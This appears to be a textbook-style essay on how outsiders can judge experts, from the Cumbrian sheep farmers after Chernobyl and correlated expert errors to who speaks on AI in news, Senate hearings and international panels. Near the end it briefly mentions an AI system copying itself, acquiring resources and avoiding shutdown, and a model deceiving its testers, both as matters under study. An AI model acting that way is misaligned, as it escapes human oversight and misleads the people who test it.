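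Lind went to a newspaper before submitting her work for peer review, which counts against her under Anderson's criteria. Readers would have done well to apply the same test in 2012, when Gilles-Éric Séralini showed his rat study to selected journalists first. But Lind has a better excuse, since the company could start spraying before a journal had reviewed her paper. Hall has not released the trial data because his contract forbids it. Anderson marks down experts who refuse to share data "for no good reason", so the councillors have to decide whether a contract is a good reason.

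Hall's track record is good because he correctly predicted that two earlier products would die out. Farmers had used both products only in dry fields.

The council also contacts 20 other specialists, and 19 agree with Hall. If their agreement is not yet a solid consensus, Anderson advises suspending judgement, but the councillors can't do that when they vote. Postponing the vote would keep the product off the fields, which is what Lind wants. The councillors don't yet know how the 19 came to agree.

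### Knowledge without a title

Titles and posts can also mislead because some people with relevant knowledge have neither. In 2002, Collins and Evans asked where public participation in technical decisions should stop. They answered that technical advice should come from people with specialist knowledge, whether or not they have certificates.

Collins and Evans distinguished contributory expertise, which is enough to add to a field's knowledge, from *interactional expertise*, which is enough only to discuss the field well with its specialists. They took the idea from their own work, since a sociologist who spends years among physicists may learn to follow and question their arguments without being able to run their experiments. Daniel Ford, the economics graduate who cross-examined reactor engineers in 1972, had acquired something similar. *Virtual diversity* (Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo,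 2024) describes a test for interactional expertise called the imitation game, in which an outsider tries to pass as a member of the group while answering questions from someone fluent in the subject.

On this view, scientists speaking outside their specialism have the same standing as any other citizen, even if they have a Nobel Prize, as George Wald did when he spoke about reactors. A farmer with decades of relevant experience could have more technical authority than they do. Everyone keeps a political say in the decision, which Collins and Evans treat as a separate right. Collins and Evans admit they have almost nothing to say about how to choose the relevant fields, beyond cases as clear as preferring astronomy to astrology. Their view therefore doesn't help the council decide whether to rely on microbiology or soil ecology.

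### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

The best-known test of these ideas comes from the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto this and other upland areas of Britain. The government said there was no risk to health. On 13 May the agriculture ministry found 1,500 becquerels of caesium per kilogram in Cumbrian lamb, above the limit of 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June it imposed a three-week ban on moving or slaughtering sheep in the affected parts of Cumbria and north Wales.

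*The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK* (Nisbet, 2026) explains why the ministry first set the ban at three weeks. Lambs lose half their caesium about every 12 days, so 1,500 becquerels would fall to about 450 in three weeks. The calculation was correct for lambs eating clean grass. Government scientists expected the new grass to be clean because research on lowland clay soils had shown that caesium binds to the clay and stays out of plants. But the soil on the hills is mostly acid and peaty, and caesium remains mobile in it, so the grass kept taking up caesium and the sheep kept eating the grass. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite.

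Griffiths (2012), then the Welsh health minister, reported that the controls originally covered 9,800 farms and more than four million sheep. In March 2012, 335 farms were still under some restriction. The last controls ended that June, after 26 years.

Brian Wynne's *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992) drew on long interviews with the Cumbrian farmers. Officials had advised them to keep their lambs until caesium levels fell, but hill farms have too little valley grass to feed a whole season's lambs for long. Farmers who waited risked starvation and disease in their flocks, and some lost compensation because they had not sold in time.

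Scientists also tested whether spreading bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would protect grazing sheep. They fenced sheep into plots treated with different amounts. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hills would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given.

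Collins and Evans conclude that the farmers had contributory expertise, and they clearly did when it came to managing hill sheep. But managing sheep does not teach anyone how caesium behaves in peat, so the ministry needed a chemist who had studied upland soils to correct its three-week forecast. Not listening to the farmers was a separate mistake, because they could have saved the ministry from a wasted experiment and from giving bad advice about when to sell.

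### Who decides what the question is?

Many farmers also wondered whether some of the caesium had come from Sellafield, the nearby nuclear site formerly called Windscale, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957. Their experience with sheep could not settle this, but the question was reasonable, and past measurements could not answer it because they covered only the coast, not the hills.

The farmers' question illustrates an objection that Wynne and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and policy at Harvard, have raised against Collins and Evans. Experts decide what the question is as well as how to answer it. In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, Jasanoff (2003) argued that the public needs to take part so it can challenge how experts have framed a problem. A rule that admits people for their specialist knowledge does not give the public that chance. Wynne had already pointed out that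 the scientific advice in Cumbria contained assumptions about the farmers. For example, it used averages over areas so large that they hid differences between farms in the same valley.

The way the restrictions ended supports this objection. For more than 20 years, officials checked whether each sheep contained more than 1,000 becquerels per kilogram. The Food Standards Agency, which had taken over from the ministry, then asked a better question, which was how much radiation people would receive from eating the lamb. After surveys in 2010 and 2011, it estimated that even people who ate a lot of it would receive at most 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the usual reference level for long-term exposure. The agency lifted the controls largely because of this change in approach.

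Collins and Evans can reply that anyone with a stake in a decision, not just specialists, may argue about what question it should address, and that expertise matters only for the technical part of the answer. Collins and colleagues add that scientists have a duty to acquire interactional expertise in communities like the farmers' and share it with other scientists. They put the duty on scientists because few research teams will include a former sheep farmer.

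Some scientists did this in Cumbria, where, according to Nisbet, they stayed on farms for several days and talked informally about their work. Those from a local institute became known for being open about uncertainty, while the ministry remained distrusted. The proposal's weakness, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge, is that a scientist may have a few superficial conversations and then claim to speak for the farmers. A panel that writes its own questions, as Danish citizen panels do, more reliably gets neglected questions asked.

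### Why twenty experts may be worth three

Consulting more scientists would not have improved the three-week forecast if they had all relied on the same research on clay soils. Goldman illustrates the general problem with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, however many followers there are.

A second expert's agreement counts as extra evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose an outsider thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then hears that an expert who is right four times in five supports it. The odds that the claim is true become 4 to 1. If a second, equally reliable expert checks the claim independently and also supports it, the odds rise to 16 to 1. But they stay at 4 to 1 if the second expert always repeats the first's view,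 or agrees with it 80 per cent of the time whether the first is right or wrong.

When experts give numbers, such as how many months a bacterium will survive, we can calculate how much their dependence matters. Suppose each of *n* experts gives an estimate equal to the true value plus an error. Each expert's errors average zero over many questions and have the same variance, *s*² (the average squared error). The average correlation between two experts' errors is *r*. If *r* is 0, one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and if *r* is 1, they all make the same error.

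Now take the average of the *n* estimates. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the errors, divided by *n*². There are *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances that average *rs*², so the variance of the average is

*s*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

The average of *m* fully independent experts would have a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of experts*, which is how many independent opinions the group is worth:

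*m* = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

For 20 experts with *r* = 0.3, this is 20 divided by 6.7, or about three.

| Average correlation of errors | 5 experts are worth | 20 experts are worth | 100 experts are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Adding experts soon stops improving the group's average judgment, because averaging cancels their separate errors but not their shared ones. However large the group, it is worth no more than 1/*r* independent experts, where *r* is the correlation between its members' errors. Four independent experts would be worth more than the 20 in the example, if all were equally accurate. Goldman likewise argues that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent.

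The formula assumes that the experts are equally accurate and that the outsider weights them equally. It applies to numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to yes-or-no opinions. It also leaves out any bias that pushes every expert in the same direction on every question, which averaging cannot reduce. People rarely know *r*, because measuring it requires a long list of the experts' past errors.

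An outsider can look for reasons that experts might share the same errors. Experts who use the same dataset inherit its faults, as toxicologists did when they relied on lead measurements from contaminated laboratories. Experts who use the same model inherit its faults too, such as the assumption about clay soil. Students of one teacher may learn the same blind spots. A common funder can leave the same questions unstudied across a whole field, as the lead industry did. The council could therefore ask Hall's 19 supporters where they got their evidence. If most of them cite the company's 12 dry fields, their agreement is weak evidence about the riverbank.

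The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that an outsider who knows of no connection between experts should treat them as independent. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same person. He seems right about small fields, where a few laboratories train nearly everyone.

### When experts agree for good reasons

*r* measures whether experts make the same errors, so agreement alone does not show that *r* is high. Twenty people who correctly multiply 17 by 24 will all say 408 without sharing any errors. Experts may likewise agree because the evidence is good and they have all understood it.

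A colleague can also add support for an expert's claim without collecting new data. Goldman gives the example of someone who listens to the first expert's reasons, looks for flaws that the expert missed, and finds none. That colleague might have disagreed if the claim had been false. Scientists often criticise one another like this, so outsiders have some reason to treat them as partly independent.

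Sharing evidence can make a group of experts more accurate even though it makes them less independent. Suppose a new dataset cuts each expert's typical error to a third but raises *r* from 0 to 0.3. The variance of each estimate falls to a ninth, so the average of 20 experts who use the dataset is as accurate as that of about 27 independent experts without it. The fact that many climate scientists use the same temperature records is therefore not a good reason to dismiss them, especially since other kinds of evidence agree with those records.

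### Scoring past predictions

Goldman thinks track records may be an outsider's best evidence, because people who could not have made a prediction can often see whether it came true. For example, few people can predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but anyone there that day can see whether one happens.

Scoring an expert this way requires predictions specific enough to be proved wrong and checkable soon enough to be useful. The ministry's three-week forecast met both conditions, and by late July 1986 hill farmers knew it was wrong. A prediction such as "The bacterium is unlikely to cause serious problems" would be much harder to score.

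Scoring experts also requires more than a few predictions. Someone who guesses on five yes-or-no questions has a 1 in 32 chance of getting them all right. Among 100 people who guess, about three will have perfect records, and those three are the most likely to be invited onto television. Luck is a less plausible explanation for success when there are many possible answers, as when a doctor repeatedly picks the right medicine from thousands.

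Experts on a new technology often have no track record to score. In 1975 nobody had seen what engineered bacteria would do outside a laboratory, and estimates of very rare reactor accidents would take too long to check. Success with an older technology may not carry over to a new one, just as results from clay did not carry over to peat. Goldman suggests that experts with proven records can vouch for others, including those they have trained. This helps identify competent people in a new field, but it also tends to select people who think alike, which raises *r*.

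Outsiders can sometimes create a small track record for experts before a decision. The council could ask Hall and Lind to predict in writing what share of the bacteria will still be alive after four weeks in sealed pots of cold, wet soil from the riverbank. An independent laboratory could then run the test before the vote. The councillors would have a scored prediction from each expert about the soil they disagree on, although a four-week test in pots cannot show what would happen over ten winters.

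## Who speaks as an expert in the debate on AI

Leading researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree in public about whether AI could kill everyone. The tests for judging experts can help citizens compare these researchers, but only if citizens hear from them. Several researchers have counted who speaks as an expert on AI in newspapers and in the US Senate. Companies are the largest or joint-largest group in most of these counts, but other groups are usually represented too.

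### In the news

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) analysed 760 articles that six British news outlets had published over eight months. A third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* adds that 12 per cent of the articles mentioned the entrepreneur Elon Musk and almost 60 per cent were about new products, announcements and initiatives. Reporters covering a new product will naturally quote the company that sells it, so part of the industry's share came from their choice of stories rather than their choice of sources.

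The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* followed in 2019 and covered only academics. It listed the 150 most cited AI specialists with university email addresses in Britain, and another 150 in the United States, then searched for their names in 114 news outlets. Ten people received 77 per cent of the mentions in Britain, and ten received 70 per cent in the United States. More than half of the people on each list received none. These percentages are shares of the mentions of people on the lists, not of all expert comment on AI.

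About a sixth of the listed academics also had ties to industry, and they received 65 per cent of the mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others. Company press offices may have helped them get noticed, but companies also hired academics who were already famous.

In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, Barakat (2024) found that 67 per cent of the people quoted in a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The newspaper called several company employees "AI experts" but described a Berkeley professor as an "outside expert". Barakat does not give the number of articles in the sample, so it is hard to tell how much chance affected the figure. At least one article was about a lawsuit by Musk's company X, which reporters could hardly cover without mentioning Musk.

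The newest count shows a more even split between companies and scientists. *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) covers 905 articles about ChatGPT and similar programs in ten German newspapers. Company representatives and scientists each made up 30 per cent of the 1,247 appearances by people quoted on the subject. Some of the scientists worked for companies or other organisations with a stake in the subject. Counting them with the company representatives changes the split to 34 per cent for companies and 26 per cent for scientists. Musk and Sam Altman, the head of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, together made up 5 per cent of the appearances, while 83 per cent of the people quoted appeared only once.

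Lüders and colleagues also sorted the experts by what they knew. About 41 per cent had practical experience of developing AI, mostly at companies. Another 25 per cent assessed its effects on society, and 20 per cent, nearly all scientists, explained how the technology works. The two people who sorted them did not agree closely enough for these figures to be exact. But German readers seem to have heard much more from people who build the systems than from independent scientists who could explain them.

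| Count | Articles | Companies | Scientists or academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | 760, in six British outlets, 2018 | 33% of sources | 17% |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, January–March 2024 | 67% of people quoted | Part of the other 33% |
| Lüders and colleagues | 905, in ten German newspapers, November 2022–April 2024 | 30%, or 34% with company-linked scientists | 30%, or 26% without them |

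Stories that quote companies are not always favourable to them. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, concluded from earlier research that reporters often took the industry's claims at face value. But *Disappointment or hype?* describes mostly cautious coverage in three leading American dailies, though the tone was more positive when a tool's developers or sellers were the only people discussing it. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) also found that North American stories stress caution more than those elsewhere, largely because North American news is more negative in general. The older finding of uncritical coverage may therefore no longer hold for the American press.

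### In the US Senate

Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) concluded that participants in six hearings held by a Senate subcommittee in 2023 and 2024 "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. Its figures are less clear. It counts ten industry representatives among 16 participants (63 per cent), but also reports that 21 people testified. If ten of the 21 came from industry, they were just under half of the witnesses. The senators also heard from critics. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who doubts many of the industry's claims, testified beside Sam Altman of OpenAI at the first hearing, and people who had left OpenAI, Google and Meta testified at the last.

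Leach has better evidence that senators repeated the industry's hopes without its caveats. Altman said OpenAI wanted to help cure cancer and address climate change oneday, but that its current systems could not. At the next hearing the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, included both among AI's "enormously productive uses". It is harder to show that the companies gave senators their ideas. Leach notes that Senator Cory Booker and William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia both said the genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it two hearings earlier. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who has long warned about AI's dangers, made one of the largest claims about its benefits, that it could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

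Six hearings are also a small sample. Chamber of Progress' *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023) covers 28 from 2023 alone. Industry witnesses have remained prominent since then. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes one example, a March 2026 hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help".

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were not enough and held nine private forums on AI in late 2023. They had 165 guests, according to Fortune (2023). Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* described the first guest list as mainly industry officials with "a sliver of civil society groups". The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* notes that the list also included Deb Raji, an expert on auditing algorithms,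 and the president of the country's largest union federation. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*, counted 13 union representatives among the 127 people at the first seven forums. The ninth forum, on national security, had 21 guests, including only two from civil society groups and one from a union.

The eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, had a better balance of views. Its 17 guests included Russell and the Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had both called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Staff of OpenAI and its rival Anthropic also attended, as did investors who thought fears of catastrophe were exaggerated. Schumer gave each guest at most 30 seconds to state the probability of doom. Russell told Miller that the people who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest. He may be right, but he had taken a side in the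 debate, and outsiders could not check his account because the forum was private.

### On international panels

International bodies have chosen their AI experts more formally. The International AI Safety Report reviews research on what the most capable AI systems can do and what could go wrong. Thirty countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) nominated its advisory panel. Bengio chaired the first full edition, published in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts, and the second, published in February 2026. Sceptics could object to a chairman who had called for a pause, though the first edition included their view. It reported that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. Weight-of-evidence reporting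 would also require the number of experts who held each view, which the first edition did not give.

The UN General Assembly wrote more detailed rules for its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which it created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The secretary-general proposes the members after an open call, considering their disciplines, regions and sex, and the Assembly appoints them. More than 2,600 people applied. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2; the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The members include Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

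The limit of two members per employer stops any one company from filling the panel. A drawback of the nationality limit is that many of the leading companies are American, but only two of the 40 members can be American. The rules also allow members to have conflicts of interest if they disclose them, and do not require a balance of views about how dangerous AI is.

### What experts and the public expect

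Checking whether a panel reflects expert opinion requires a survey of experts, and the result depends on which experts the survey includes. Anthropic polled its own staff and American adults in August 2026 and published the results that October in *The AI expectations gap*. Ninety-one per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly on how fast it would improve. Anthropic's staff may be better informed, since they work with models before the public sees them. But they share an employer, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to join an AI company.

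For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked an outside panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical, assuming that this happens by 2100. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting events. Outperforming strong professionals in every such occupation is much harder than making one great discovery, so the panel was not contradicting Anthropic's staff. Still, if a reporter cited only one of these surveys, the choice would greatly change readers' idea of what experts expect.

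Academic experts are more favourable to AI than the public. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to rate possible developments from a list of 71. The experts generally thought the developments were more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups had similar views on AI that diagnoses illness, but differed about AI that decides legal cases or makes political decisions. Experts' opinions deserve less weight on those uses, because knowing how to build a system does not qualify someone to say whether it should, for example, judge a defendant.

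Experts can view AI favourably overall and still worry about disaster. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent put the chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similar catastrophe at 5 per cent. Between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question's wording, put it at 10 per cent or more. Only about 15 per cent of those invited responded, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. Even so, the survey makes it hard to describe concern about extinction as either a fringe view or a settled one among AI researchers.

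In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI, all specialists in the subject, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why informed people disagree so much about the existential risk from AI. They spent about two months discussing each other's arguments and looking for predictions that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports that neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 per cent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 per cent.

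One of the best questions for narrowing the gap between the sceptics and the worried group was whether independent testers would show by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap. The groups were much closer about the next thousand years, with the sceptics seeing a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm in that time and the worried group a 40 per cent chance. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon the harm might come. These results suggest that a committee with members from both sides should not expect to agree on one figure, and would do better to publish both with the reasons for each.

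### Who dominates?

The counts support a weaker claim than the one made by critics of the industry such as Leach, who argue that company voices dominate. Even 67 per cent of the quotations is well short of nearly all of them. But companies can also influence experts whom these counts list as academics. Leach cites research showing that almost every start-up and even AI research laboratories depend on Microsoft, Amazon and Google for computing power. Some academics split their time between a university and a company, though a British journalist exaggerated in telling the Reuters Institute in 2019 that "every academic in the field" ended up working at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Employees who criticise the technology can lose their jobs. In 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, in a dispute over a paper on the harms of large language models, though the company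 said she had resigned.

Blue and Hogan (2024) argue in *Getting democracy wrong* that a different group leads the debate, a well-funded network focused on catastrophes in the distant future. Their main example is the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of 23 voluntary principles. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce catastrophic risks from technology, produced them at an invitation-only conference in 2017, at the site of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. Blue and Hogan object that the public had no say in the agenda and that leading critics of present-day AI, including Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender, were absent. They argue that talk of future superintelligence distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination and surveillance.

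Blue and Hogan's criticism of the guest list is fair. The institute kept only principles that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, a threshold that means little if the organisers did not invite likely objectors. But only five of the 23 principles are listed under longer-term issues. Others concern privacy, safety and sharing the benefits of AI, though Blue and Hogan are right that many are vague.

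Blue and Hogan contrast the 2017 organisers, who had financial interests in AI, with the publicly funded scientists of 1975. The contrast is weaker than they suggest, since two universities had already applied to patent the technique discussed in 1975.

Blue and Hogan argue that this network strengthens the industry's control. That is hard to reconcile with the institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The letter attracted more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company stopped. It may have influenced news coverage more than it influenced the companies. In Germany, coverage of ChatGPT and similar programs peaked around the time of the letter, and in April newspapers quoted more people who assessed the technology's effects. A group can therefore influence what reporters ask about even when most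 of the people they quote come from elsewhere.

Others reply that the people who build AI know the most about it and so should be heard, especially when they warn against their own interests. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make today's systems possible, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. Warnings like these are more convincing than Altman's statement to senators that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", because he had little to lose by making it, and investors may even have taken it as a sign of how powerful his product was.

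Some critics suspect that companies warn about AI to get rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Guests at the eighth Senate forum said that those present quickly rejected this idea, but several of them worked for or invested in AI companies. Even a sincere engineer, who may be the best witness on whether a model deceives its testers, has no special knowledge of how the model will affect wages.

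### How likely must a disaster be?

The philosopher Huw Price thinks commentators have set the wrong standard for taking warnings of an AI catastrophe seriously. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His main target is a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and address present risks. Price replies that society can address both kinds of risk. He also argues that people who dismiss the danger have a heavier burden of proof and must be extremely sure, because everyone could die if they are wrong, whereas needless worry would only waste some effort.

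Price compares the debate with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its rubber seals fail. NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. For AI, Price suggests a much stricter standard based on commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident per ten million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound.

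Price answers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for an AI disaster. He replies that nobody had run large trials of the shuttle either, and that decision makers often have to rely on experts' rough estimates. The second is that his rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a terrible enough outcome. He concedes that the worry is reasonable but says it does not apply here, because the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

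The sceptics' estimate in the forecasting exercise supports Price on this last point. A 0.12 per cent chance of killing nearly all of the world's eight billion people amounts to almost ten million expected deaths, so the risk would deserve serious study even if the sceptics were right. But Price's rule does not determine how much to spend on reducing the risk, or whether a pause would do more good than harm. It also depends on choosing the right experts, since he relies on their judgement to separate real risks from imaginary ones. Price used to help run a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so critics might place him in the network that Blue and Hogan describe.

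### How far the nuclear comparison goes

The AI debate most resembles the early nuclear debate in who has the evidence. A few companies have the strongest models, the records of how they trained them, and the results of tests on systems they have not released. An outside scientist who doubts a company's safety claims often has to rely on what the company chooses to publish, much as critics of the Atomic Energy Commission had to rely on its reports until they obtained its internal memos.

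The comparison with nuclear scientists fails because AI researchers have more employers to choose from. A nuclear scientist who fell out with the Atomic Energy Commission had few other places to go, but an AI researcher who leaves Google can join a competitor, a university or a government institute. Companies also have a reason to point out each other's failures. Outsiders can test many models themselves because some developers let anyone download them, while outsiders in 1971 could not get a reactor to test.

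Leading AI researchers also volunteer their disagreements in public. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) lists Bengio, Hinton and Russell among the bill's supporters. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Bengio and Hinton and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it, as did Meta and Google. The governor vetoed the bill.

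Competing AI companies do not always provide independent opinions. Their researchers often trained in the same university departments, build similar systems and rely on many of the same tests. The companies also share an interest in being allowed to continue developing AI.
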